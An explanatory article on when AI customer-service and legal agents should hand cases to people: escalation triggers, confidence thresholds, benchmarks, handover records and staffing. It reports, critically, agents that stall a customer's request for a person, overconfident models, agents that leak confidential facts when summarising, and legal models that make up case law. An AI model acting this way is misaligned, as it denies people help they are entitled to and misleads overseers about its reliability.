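DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also prohibits the company from advertising, without sufficient evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

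The order concerns advertising. It doesn't prohibit DoNotPay from offering automated legal help or require a lawyer to review each document. A company that made modest claims and tested them could comply without a lawyer in the conversation, though state rules on practising law would still apply.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has taken a different approach by checking an AI-based law firm's safeguards before authorising it. Garfield.Law, which it approved in spring 2025, helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Other law firms can offer its system under their own brand, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The SRA says the system can't propose case law, which language models tend to make up, and takes a step only when the client has approved it. Named solicitors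 are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

*Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Garfield also has a lawyer check any document that a language model helped to write before it is sent. The client's approval can't replace this check. A plumber chasing a £900 invoice can see that the sum and the customer's name are right, but he probably won't notice a flaw in the legal claim.

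LawFairy, which the regulator authorised in February 2026, divides its immigration work differently. Its software applies fixed rules where eligibility depends on objective criteria, and a person handles cases that depend on credibility or the right to family life. The lawyer Sönke Lund warned in Thomas's article that such a system may not detect when a case involves an exception or discretion that its rules don't cover. The applicant might then receive a confident refusal instead of being handed over to a person.

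### People who can't afford a lawyer

Many people who ask software for legal help have nobody else to ask. Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's €600 deposit without a good reason, and a lawyer charges €250 an hour. Three hours of work would cost more than she could recover. If the law makes an agent stop as soon as her question calls for advice, and she can't pay anyone to take over, she may lose her money. The agent's advice should then be compared with no advice at all. Automation can make it worth pursuing debts too small to justify a lawyer's fee. Prices at Garfield, an AI law firm, start at £2, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* (2025).

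One reply is that bad advice can be worse than none. A tenant who wrongly stops paying rent may lose her flat, and she is less able than a lawyer to spot the mistake. Nippon alleges that Dela Torre already had a lawyer's answer and used ChatGPT to get a different one, and that Nippon had to pay to respond to the filings. The case shows that cheap legal help can cost other people money, though one person's motions don't show what most people do with such advice.

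Defenders of human review can also point out that a lawyer needn't take over each conversation. Garfield keeps its prices low even though lawyers check documents and are responsible for the results. This works partly because debt claims are similar. Human review would be much more expensive in a custody dispute, where a lawyer might need an hour to learn the facts.

Philip Young, Garfield's co-founder, told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to adjust what the system produces, and that the human in the loop may soon be more of a risk than a benefit. He may be right about routine letters, but he has a commercial interest in removing the lawyers, and a low rate of changes could also mean that they have stopped looking closely. A regulator could check this by adding known errors to a sample of documents and counting how many the lawyers catch.

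It seems reasonable to let supervised software help with small, repetitive claims, and to insist on a lawyer where one mistake could leave somebody without a home or the right to stay in a country. When an agent has to stop helping a tenant, for example, it should still give her more than a list of law firms she can't afford. It can explain the general rule, tell her about any deadline, help her put her documents in order, and give her the number of a free advice service. If the service can't see her before her court date, the agent can also tell her how to ask the court for more time.

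## How can an agent tell when to hand over?

Four kinds of escalation trigger can help an AI agent recognise when it must hand over to a person: fixed rules about decisions reserved for people, a customer's request for a person, signs that the conversation is failing, and an estimate that the agent is probably wrong. A company should apply them in that order, because the fixed rules depend least on the model's judgement and the estimate depends most on it. A later trigger can add a handover but should never cancel one. For example, if a cardholder asks for a person, the agent should hand over even if it is 99 percent sure of its answer.

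### Rules the model cannot override

A bank can most safely enforce a reserved decision outside the model, by choosing which tools to connect to its agent. If the agent has a tool for opening a dispute but none for rejecting one, it can't reject the cardholder's claim in the bank's records, whatever happens in the conversation. An instruction such as "never refuse a disputed payment" gives weaker protection, because the model may misapply it or a customer may talk the agent out of it. Refund limits work the same way when the payment system enforces them.

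Withholding a tool doesn't control what the agent writes, so the agent could still tell the cardholder that the bank does not normally refund confirmed payments. The bank can reduce this risk by sending every decision on a claim as a fixed text, which the system releases only after an officer has entered the decision. A second program can check the agent's messages for anything that sounds like a refusal.

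Withholding a tool from an agent doesn't ensure a handover either. An agent that can't refuse a claim might keep asking questions until the cardholder gives up, so opening the dispute should automatically put the case in the officer's queue.

The rule still depends on a person or system recognising the type of case. If the cardholder writes "what's this €480 thing?" and the agent treats it as a question about her statement, no dispute opens. Where possible, the bank should trigger the handover using facts from its own records, such as the amount, a new payee or a blocked account, because these don't depend on how the customer words her message.

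### When the customer asks for a person

Current language models can recognise most ways of asking for a person, but responding correctly is harder. *XYEval* (2026) reproduces a simulated telephone-support chat in which a customer can't send picture messages and says that a human agent would solve the problem. The AI agent replies that it understands the frustration and suggests checking Wi-Fi calling and app permissions first. It transfers the customer only after they have checked both without success and demanded a person again.

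*XYEval* studies agents that go along with bad suggestions from users, and describes this transfer as a concession to a persistent demand. Under California's AB 1609, however, the 15 minutes would arguably have been running since the customer's first message, and New York City's proposed rule would not allow the extra steps. The company and its lawyers should decide whether an agent tries once more before transferring somebody, rather than leaving that decision to the model in each chat.

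A system can use counts, as well as the language model's judgement, to decide when to hand over. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service system already in use, in which a language model reads each message and proposes an answer, a clarifying question or a handover. Ordinary program code counts the clarifying questions and the requests for a person, and decides whether the proposal goes ahead. An agent that judges each message separately can keep asking clarifying questions indefinitely, because each one looks reasonable by itself. If the limit is two, the code stops the agent before it asks a third.

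The counts return to zero when the customer changes the subject, so that an old problem doesn't affect a new one. But if the model files a customer's third complaint about a missing parcel under "payments", the count could restart by mistake. The limit on requests for a person should be one. If a company sets it at two, every customer has to ask twice, which is hard to reconcile with a duty of access on request.

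Wu and colleagues present their limits as settings rather than as something they tested. Reviewers of real conversations judged the new system right in 89.52 percent of cases and its predecessor in 79.00 percent. But the researchers haven't finished labelling whether the system chose the right action, so the results don't show how many customers should have reached a person and didn't.

### Repetition and distress

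*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) argues that a high handover rate does not necessarily mean the AI has failed. It also argues that the system should start the handover itself instead of waiting for a frustrated customer to ask repeatedly. This seems right, because many customers never ask. To do this, the system needs a definition of a failing conversation.

Repetition is the easiest sign to define. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) treats a handover as warranted once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, including by rephrasing it or complaining that it is still unresolved. For example, a customer who writes "Where's my parcel?", "You still haven't told me where it is" and "That didn't help" has raised the same request three times. A message doesn't count if it adds a new condition, asks a separate question or brings information that changes the situation.

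Even this rule is hard to apply. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a blender that hasn't arrived. In her second message, she says the tracking page shows that someone at her address signed for it. In her third, she says that nobody there has it and she still wants her money. An early version of the checking program counted three repetitions. The correct count under the rule was two, because the second message changed the problem from a late parcel to a disputed delivery. The agent was therefore right to keep the case and ask her to wait three to five business days.

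That reading of the rule is correct, but a shop might still want a person to see this case as soon as the facts are disputed. Counting repetitions finds stalled conversations, but it can't identify a serious case that the customer has explained only once.

Distress is harder to detect. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the bank NatWest built to question customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and to sort their cases for specialist teams. A separate language model checks whether the chat should end, for example because the customer wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability. If so, it directs the customer to another route, such as a direct telephone line to a specialist team.

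The bank's researchers report precision and recall above 90 percent for these triggers. *Precision* is the share of the system's handovers that were necessary, and *recall* is the share of necessary handovers that it made. They measured both with a set of trigger phrases, which people in distress don't always use. The widow who doesn't see how she will go on might only write, "I suppose I'll have to manage the bills now."

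Precision also depends on how common vulnerable customers are. Suppose half the messages in a test need a handover, and the system catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the rest. Its precision is 90 percent. Among 1,000 real customers of whom 50 are vulnerable, the same system would catch 45, miss five and wrongly flag 95 others. Only 45 of its 140 handovers, or 32 percent, would be necessary. A bank might accept that, because a needless handover does little harm and a missed one could be very serious, but it should hire enough staff for 140 handovers rather than 50.

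Most of the study's evidence comes from about 3,000 synthetic cases, in which a language model simulated customers based on old telephone transcripts. In those tests, the agent sorted cases up to 30.6 percent more accurately than the bank's existing telephone menu. When the bank's experts played the customers, the gain was 16.0 percent. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the smaller gain with real people is a reason to be cautious about the synthetic results.

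Atreya and colleagues also had a language model give conversations yes-or-no ratings. These matched the experts' ratings 79 to 92 percent of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60 percent of the time on empathy and frustration. Tossing a coin would produce about 50 percent agreement. When Wang and colleagues checked automated labels for their Alibaba experiment, they found that the model had rated a customer's mood as entirely neutral because the complaint began with "Hello", while the human annotator had not rated it as neutral. A company should therefore be slow to conclude from an automated score that its customers are content.

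### How sure does the agent need to be?

When none of these triggers applies, the company can compare the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is right. If the agent decides alone, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error. If it hands over, the company pays for a review instead. Handing over is cheaper when

cost of review < (1 − *p*) × cost of error,

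which is the same as

*p* < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of error).

Suppose a shop pays €8 for an employee to check a decision. If a mistake would cost €400, the agent should hand over whenever it is less than 98 percent likely to be right (1 − 8/400 = 0.98). If a mistake would cost €20, the threshold is 60 percent (1 − 8/20 = 0.60), the same as for the bank that counted only the cost of handling a complaint. An agent that is 70 percent likely to be right should make the €20 decision itself and hand over the €400 one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, as long as the agent accurately estimates how likely it is to be right.

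The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. If she is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a handover costs €8 plus a 5 percent chance of losing €400, and the threshold for the larger claim falls from 0.98 to 0.93. A company with tired or badly informed reviewers would get more decisions right by sending them fewer cases, though improving the reviews would help more.

An inaccurate estimate can be expensive, especially when the agent is overconfident. Suppose the agent is 94 percent likely to be right about a €400 claim but estimates 99 percent. It keeps the case because its estimate is above the 98 percent threshold. The shop saves an €8 review but takes on an expected loss of €24 (6 percent of €400), which wastes €16. If the agent is instead 99 percent likely to be right but estimates 94 percent, the shop pays €8 for a review to avoid an expected loss of €4, which wastes €4. A needless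 review can waste at most the €8 it costs, but a missed escalation can lose nearly the whole €400.

### When nobody can agree on the cost of a mistake

The formula requires a monetary value for the harm, but some harms have no agreed value. If a lender's agent wrongly refuses a payment break and the borrower loses his flat, one manager might put the harm at €10,000 and another at €100,000. If a review costs €8, the thresholds are 0.9992 and 0.99992, so whether the agent keeps the case depends on which manager chose the figure.

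Any company would also find such a threshold hard to check. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent is wrong in fewer than 8 cases out of 10,000, a lender would need about 3,750 test cases with no mistakes. The shop would need about 150 for its threshold of 0.98.

At €100,000, the formula equates one lost home with 12,500 saved reviews, and many people would reject such an exchange on moral grounds, whatever the price. A defender could reply that every lender makes such exchanges when it decides how many officers to employ, and that stating the price is more honest than hiding it. That is a fair point about budgets, but the borrower never agreed to the price, and the lender gains from setting it low. Reserving the refusal for a person avoids both problems, and when the law requires a person to decide, it is the only option.

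Language models may already hand over more readily when a choice is plainly moral. In a side test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. The models escalated 68 to 100 percent of them, and the rate changed little when they were given information about how accurate their answers were likely to be. An ordinary refusal of a payment break doesn't resemble these dilemmas, so a lender can't count on a model to be as cautious about it.

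### Eight models with very different thresholds

The main part of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study tests whether models escalate at sensible points when a decision is less dramatic. The researchers gave eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, tasks for which they had records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films somebody would prefer.

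Each test had two steps. First, the model read a case and a statement of how reliable a simple rule was, for example that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. Then it saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers ran 250 cases in most conditions and calculated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

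The last column below applies the formula to those thresholds, assuming a review costs €8. It shows how much a mistake would have to cost for the model's behaviour to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | €17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | €18 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | €42 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | €53 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | €89 |
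| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | €100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100 percent means that, on the researchers' fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if its predictions were always right. A model's size doesn't predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini has a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A shop that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano to save money could see its handovers rise sharply with the same policy.

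The researchers then left out the reliability statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalations. This test produced the 66 percent overconfidence rate mentioned earlier (201 of 304 combinations). The inferred estimates ranged from 76 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 97 percent for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' actual average accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent. Mixtral was overconfident but still escalated often, so a company has to measure confidence and caution separately.

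Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80 percent against an actual 78 percent, but it was 38 points too low in one set of loan cases and 27 points too high in one set of Wikipedia comments. A bank that checks its agent's confidence only as an average across all conversations could miss that it is far too high for disputed payments.

### Can a company correct the threshold?

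The simplest remedy is to tell the model how bad a mistake is compared with an escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75 percent sure of being right. They then counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
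| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither reasoning nor a line in the prompt about the cost of errors achieved much by itself. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so it acted on too many doubtful predictions. With both changes, it still chose wrongly in about one case in five. The prompt line is easy to add and worth trying, but a bank can't rely on it to protect customers.

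Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the statement, calculated the expected cost and compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in nearly every case, including the film choices, which were not in its training.

However, the trained model had learned to use an estimate of its accuracy but not to produce a good one. Without the reliability statement, it made up a figure, typically between 75 and 85 percent, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. Its score fell to about 84 percent overall, and to between 48 and 68 percent when an error counted as four times as bad as an escalation.

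The study's design limits how far its results apply to customer service. An agent in a real conversation isn't told that claims like the customer's are 91 percent likely to be genuine. The tasks all had two possible answers, whereas a real agent can also ask a question, offer part of a refund or explain a rule. The study treated costs as known and fixed, and it involved no live customers. Newer models will also have different thresholds. The finding most likely to last is that a company can't guess a model's threshold and must measure it again whenever it changes the model.

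A bank could measure its own agent's accuracy by having officers decide 300 past disputes without seeing the agent's answers, then comparing their decisions with the agent's. If the agent got six wrong, its measured error rate would be 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 4 percent. For a claim with a threshold of 0.98, that estimate isn't precise enough to let the agent decide alone. An agent that is accurate on average may be unreliable on unusual cases, so the bank should still hand over claims in which the evidence conflicts, such as when its log shows a confirmation but the cardholder denies making the payment.

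### Counting missed and needless escalations

A company also has to check whether its triggers work. Mazza and Levi split this into two questions, whether the conversation warranted a handover and whether the agent's last reply made one. For the blender case, their program asks a small language model each question, and a few lines of code compare the answers. A reply counts as a handover if it transfers the customer, opens a ticket for a human specialist or says that a person will get in touch. Giving the customer a phone number or email address to try doesn't count.

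The method was tested on 286 customer service dialogues that people had labelled. The agent had rightly handed over in 74, rightly kept the case in 73, missed a needed handover in 69 and handed over needlessly in 70, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The small model GPT-5.4-nano judged 56 percent correctly when given the whole rule in one prompt, and 82 percent when using the compiled program. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 69 to 95 percent. A rival method did slightly better with two of the three small models tested, and GPT-5.5, a large model with extended reasoning, scored 89 percent without either method.

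The researchers estimate that running the program with an inexpensive model costs 46 times less than asking Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, so a shop could afford to check every conversation instead of a sample. But the scores measure only how well the checker applies one rule about repetition, not whether three repetitions is the right rule. They also don't measure how often real agents fail, because the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of each outcome.

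Overall accuracy is misleading in ordinary traffic because most conversations don't need a person. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers need one, and the agent hands over 150, including 80 of those 100. It has missed 20 and handed over 70 needlessly, so it was right in 910 cases, or 91 percent. An agent that never hands over would be right in 900, or 90 percent.

The company should report two rates instead. The missed rate is the share of customers who needed a person but didn't get one, which is 20 out of 100, or 20 percent. The needless rate is the share of handovers that weren't needed, which is 70 out of 150, or 47 percent. Missed cases can cost more even though their rate is lower. If each one costs €400, the 20 missed cases cost €8,000, while the 70 needless handovers cost €560 at €8 a review.

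Needless escalations are easy to count because employees receive them and can mark them. Missed escalations are among the 850 conversations the agent kept, where they look like successes. If the company reads 200 of these conversations at random, it can expect to find about five missed escalations. It will find more by also reading conversations where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm, such as those where the customer left without replying, contacted the company again within a week, or asked for money and didn't get it. It still needs the random sample to estimate the overall rate of missed escalations.

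### Benchmarks with a transfer to a person

Several public benchmarks let an agent transfer a customer to a person. The best known belong to the tau-bench family. In these, a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and the agent must solve the customer's problem while following a written policy. According to *TabAgent* (2026), the domains of one version, τ²-bench, share a tool for transferring the customer to a person.

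The scores combine transfers with everything else the agent has to do. *Tau knowledge*, a page by Sierra, which sells customer service agents, puts the remaining room for improvement on its banking tasks at about 63 percentage points, which implies that the best agent tested completed only about 37 percent of them on a single attempt. Newer models may have done better since. The figure is a reason to doubt that agents can handle complicated banking requests alone, but it doesn't measure how often they fail to hand over, because an agent can also fail a task by misreading a document or changing the wrong account.

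The simulated customers cause further problems. *τ²-Bench* (2025) examined eight errors by its simulated telephone customers. In all eight, the customer ended the chat before the agent could make the transfer, as if it had already happened. If the task required a transfer, the agent failed through no fault of its own. In another case, the customer was supposed to ask for a person if no outbound flight was available, but booked the return flight instead. *J-tau* (2026) adds that tau-bench still contains tasks nobody can solve, and that its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers with real people, kept the agent and the scoring the same, and found that real and simulated customers behave differently.

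Automated judges can also be inconsistent about whether a transfer was necessary. In *MM-tau-p²* (2026), the judge was originally told to accept a transfer "only if absolutely necessary", and its verdicts varied between runs. The researchers then specified that cases involving a locked SIM card must always go to a person. This settled two of the disputed cases, but the judge still gave split verdicts in three others involving locked SIM cards.

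The words "only if absolutely necessary" reflect a company's interest in keeping cases away from its staff. An agent trained to score well under such a rule may resist customers' requests for a person, the opposite of what California's law and New York's proposal require. Before relying on a benchmark, a company should therefore check the benchmark's policy on such requests.

Companies could copy the design of a healthcare benchmark, *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), which presents each of 40 handwritten workflows in several versions. In one version the information is complete. In the others, something is missing, out of date or contradictory, or a risk appears late in the conversation. The openly available models it tested did well on the complete versions but often failed to escalate the altered ones. Some answered as if the contradiction weren't there,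 while others hedged without passing the case on. Prompt instructions about handling uncertainty sometimes made performance worse. The episodes were simulated, so the results don't predict what would happen in a clinic.

A bank could do the same with its own cases. It would take 50 disputes that its agent handled correctly and change one fact in each so that a person ought to take over. In the cardholder's case, it might add one sentence saying that a man from "the bank's security team" was on the phone when she confirmed the payment. The bank could then run both versions of each dispute through the agent and count how often the change leads to a handover.

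## What must happen between the agent's stop and the person's answer?

When an AI agent stops, nobody is working on the customer's case until a person accepts it. During that gap, the company has to protect the customer's position and get the case to someone who can decide it. This takes an agreed sequence of steps, a good handover record, enough staff and a safe default for when nobody answers.

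### The sequence, and who is responsible

The table follows the cardholder's €480 claim from Saturday evening. The bank is accountable to her throughout, but a person inside the bank, not the agent, must also be responsible for the claim at every moment.

| Step | What happens to the claim | Who is responsible inside the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The agent can no longer change the claim, and the card stays blocked | The manager in charge of the agent |
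| Tell the customer | She learns who will decide, and by when | The manager in charge of the agent |
| Choose the queue | The claim goes to officers who may approve €480 | The disputes manager, once it enters the queue |
| Pass the record | The officers can see the record and the conversation | The disputes manager |
| Accept | One officer takes the claim under her own name | That officer |
| Confirm the outcome | She decides, tells the cardholder and checks that any refund arrived | That officer, until she closes the claim |

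The freeze has to cover actions already under way. If the agent started a refund just before it stopped, the system should complete or cancel the refund and record which it did, or the officer may pay a second time. The record alone doesn't prevent this. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had AI models take over each other's unfinished work. In 2 of 114 attempts at 19 tasks, the new model updated a delivery address again, even though the record plainly showed that the earlier model had already updated it. The payment system should therefore reject a second refund for the same claim, whoever requests it. The freeze should also stop timers, such as one that closes a claim after 48 hours of silence.

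The bank could tell the cardholder, "Your card is blocked and a new one is on its way. A disputes officer will decide about the €480 by 6 p.m. on Monday. You can add information here until then." The bank should base the time on its actual queue. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, New York City's proposed rule would require customers to be given an estimated wait along with the route to a person.

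When choosing a queue, the company needs to consider authority as well as skill. An employee who understands fraud but can only approve €200 would have to pass the cardholder on, making her wait twice. In its documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, Microsoft suggests routing by the last topic, the customer's latest words and her language. The rule that triggered the escalation is a better guide than the last topic, because if the cardholder's final question was when her new card would arrive, her claim could end up with the card delivery team.

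One named officer should have to take a deliberate step to accept the case. If she doesn't accept it within, say, five minutes, it should return to the front of the queue. She should also be able to decline it, for example because she knows the customer. Copilot Studio marks a conversation as escalated when it reaches the transfer step, so its count of escalations can include customers whom nobody has answered. A company should count accepted cases instead. In the Alibaba experiment by Wang and colleagues, every chat the agent handled already had a designated worker. This avoids the gap in responsibility but requires somebody to be available from the start.

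A case can still go wrong after the officer clicks "approve". A refund can fail because the account number is wrong, or a letter can go to an old address. If the cardholder replies that the money hasn't arrived, her message should go straight back to the same officer, without going through the agent again.

### What belongs in the handover record

*Agentic Metacognition* proposes giving the person much of what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists, along with the full conversation and a summary of the agent's "thinking process". That summary may be false, so the record should instead use the system's log to name the rule that triggered the handover.

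For the cardholder, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity checks | Fingerprint login on her usual phone, 19:42; no other check |
| Request in her own words | "I did not make this payment" |
| Actions taken | Card blocked at 19:46; new card ordered at 19:47 |
| Promises made | A decision by 6 p.m. on Monday |
| Rule that triggered the handover | An officer must decide disputes over confirmed payments |
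| Deadlines running | Refund due by the end of Monday if the payment was unauthorised |
| Not known | Whether anyone was on the phone when she confirmed; where the shop sent the goods |

The entry for identity checks should list which checks took place, because "verified" could mean anything from a fingerprint login to a date of birth. A fingerprint login may be enough to discuss a payment, but the officer might want a further check before sending money to a different account. The record should also include any promises the agent made, because the cardholder will hold the bank to them even if the officer doesn't know about them.

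A company is most likely to omit the field for what the agent doesn't know. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that take over interrupted work, describes a structured record with separate fields for what remains uncertain, what the successor should verify and what may need undoing. A bank can use the same fields if they distinguish "the agent didn't ask" from "the customer didn't answer". An officer who sees only a blank next to "Was anyone on the phone?" may take it for a no.

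A commercial product may not supply all this. By default, Copilot Studio passes on the topics, the customer's phrases, the language and an optional private message. The company has to define its own fields for identity checks, promises and deadlines. It should choose distinct field names, because when two topics use similar ones, the product keeps only the most recently defined value. If a customer disputes a €60 payment and then a €480 one, the officer might see only the second amount.

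### Why a summary is not enough

A summary saves the officer time, but it can leave out the fact that matters most, as it did with the cardholder's phone call. In Li and colleagues' tests, one AI model continued another's work on 739 invented tasks, such as an unfinished change to an order. With the full history, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9 percent of the tasks. That fell to 52.1 percent with a structured record, 44.7 percent with only the most recent messages, and 42.8 percent with a prose summary.

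The researchers limited the summaries to the length of the structured record, which cut some of them off, but the structured record still scored higher in a subset of tasks with complete summaries. The results don't show how well a person would do, since officers read more slowly than models and skip things. One of the six models got a lower average score with the structured record than with recent messages, so a company should test its format on the people who will use it.

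The full history didn't solve everything either. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 85.3 percent of tasks when the researchers gave it the expected facts directly, far more than when it had to work them out from the conversation. An officer faces the same difficulty with a 90-message chat in which the customer corrects herself twice. *Handoff Debt* found that summaries were competitive in several tests but could hurt when they left out crucial evidence or the successor trusted them too much.

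The officer therefore needs both the record and the conversation. Each statement in the record should link to the message it came from, so that when she reads "customer confirmed the payment", she can open that message and see "he told me to press confirm" in the next line. If a decision depends on what the customer says happened, she should read all of the customer's messages, which are usually a small part of the chat.

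### Limiting sensitive information

A handover can also pass on too much. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents summarise conversations for other agents when those conversations contain restrictions such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well facts and restrictions survived, with 1 meaning that everything survived word for word. When they cut GPT-5-mini's summaries to 25 words, the score for restrictions fell from 0.95 to 0.69, while the score for facts stayed above 0.99. An agent that receives a fact without its restriction has no reason to keep it private.

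The wording of a restriction made a large difference. GPT-5-mini disclosed the private fact in 35 of 48 tests when advised to "use discretion", but in only 2 when told that the fact was confidential. Attaching a correct list of permitted readers to each fact prevented disclosure in all 48 tests for two models and in 44 for a third. When the researchers reversed the lists, the models leaked in 35 to 44 of the 48 tests, so a list protects the customer only if it is right. The scenarios were invented and the readers were AI agents, but a human manager who receives a diagnosis without its restriction could easily mention it in a meeting too.

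For the employee who needs Thursdays free for chemotherapy, the scheduling system should enforce the restriction itself, so that her manager sees only that HR is deciding on her request. Deleting the word "chemotherapy" is a weaker safeguard, since "her next infusion" reveals much the same. In the same study, two outside reviewers agreed that 10 of 130 outputs still disclosed something private after software had removed the forbidden phrases.

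This limits how much of the source conversation the company can show. A payments officer doesn't need to see a remark about a customer's divorce. The system can hide the remark, mark where it was and let her open it if she gives a reason. Without the mark, she would believe she had read everything.

### How many people must be on duty?

A good record helps only if someone is free to read it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, applies a standard queueing formula, Erlang C, to escalations. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short cases and a few very long ones), and nobody gives up waiting.

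Let λ be the number of handovers an hour, μ the number one person can finish in an hour, and *c* the number of people on duty. The workload is *a* = λ ÷ μ, the average number of people it keeps busy. If *c* is greater than *a*, the probability that a customer has to wait at all is

P(wait) = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

The probability that she waits longer than *t* hours is

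P(wait longer than t) = P(wait) × e^(−(cμ − λ)t).

If 60 handovers arrive each hour and each takes 12 minutes, μ is 5 and there is enough work to keep 12 people fully busy. With 13 people on duty, about 70 percent of customers wait, and about 20 percent (0.70 × e^(−1.25)) wait more than 15 minutes. The table shows other combinations.

| Handovers an hour | Minutes each | Staff | Average wait | Customers who wait over 15 minutes |
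|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 12 | Keeps growing | Eventually nearly all |
| 60 | 12 | 13 | 8 minutes | 20% |
| 60 | 12 | 14 | 3 minutes | 4% |
| 70 | 12 | 14 | Keeps growing | Eventually nearly all |
| 70 | 12 | 16 | 3 minutes | 4% |
| 60 | 14 | 14 | Keeps growing | Eventually nearly all |
| 60 | 10 | 12 | 2 minutes | 2% |

Twelve people can keep up with a workload of 12 only if they are never idle. Whenever a quiet spell leaves somebody without a case, the team loses time it can't recover, and the next busy spell adds to the queue. The average wait is also a poor figure to promise customers. With 13 people it is about eight minutes, but one customer in ten waits more than 23.

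The last two rows show the effect of handling time. If a better record saves two minutes a case, customers wait less with 12 officers than they did with 14. If officers need two more minutes a case to read the conversation, 14 can no longer keep up. The bank should hire enough officers to cover that reading time rather than tell them to skip it.

More sensitive triggers also require more staff. If a bank makes its agent more cautious and handovers rise from 60 to 70 an hour, it needs two more people to keep the share of long waits at 4 percent. *SARC* concludes that a company can't choose its triggers separately from its staffing, and *Learning When to Automate* (2026) similarly treats the degree of automation and the use of limited human capacity as one decision. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which models companies that offer chatbots and human staff, finds that adding a chatbot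 doesn't necessarily reduce staffing and may instead make it worthwhile for staff to give better service. The agent also tends to take the short cases, so those left for people may take longer on average than before.

The formula doesn't account for customers hanging up or arriving in bunches, for instance after a payment system fails. When some hang up, the queue gets shorter for everyone else and the service looks better than it is. The formula also counts only people at their desks. If staff spend a quarter of their paid hours on breaks, training and sick leave, keeping 14 on duty takes about 19 on the rota.

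### Safe defaults when nobody answers

*SARC* requires the system to treat an agent's action as denied if nobody can answer while the action is still reversible. This default is right for a suspicious transfer or a dismissal, but wrong for a refund, because the bank reserved refund denials for a person. The company has to choose the default for each kind of case.

| Case | Safe default | Harm that remains |
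|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The employee keeps her job and her pay | She works on without knowing where she stands |
| Suspicious transfer | The money stays in the account | A genuine payment arrives late |
| Cancellation | The date of the customer's message counts, and charges stop | A customer who changes her mind may find her service interrupted |
| Disputed payment | A provisional credit before the legal deadline | The bank may have to take it back |
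| Request for a chair at the till | The employee may sit until HR decides | The employer may have to rearrange the till |
| Unfinished job interview | The application stays open | The employer may fill the job meanwhile |

Preserving a cancellation date takes little effort and prevents a common loss. If a gym customer cancels on 30 November and nobody reads her message until 4 December, keeping the November date saves her from paying €40 for another month. The last row is harder, because keeping an application open doesn't help the applicant once the job is gone. The recruiter should keep one place unfilled until she has dealt with the unfinished interviews.

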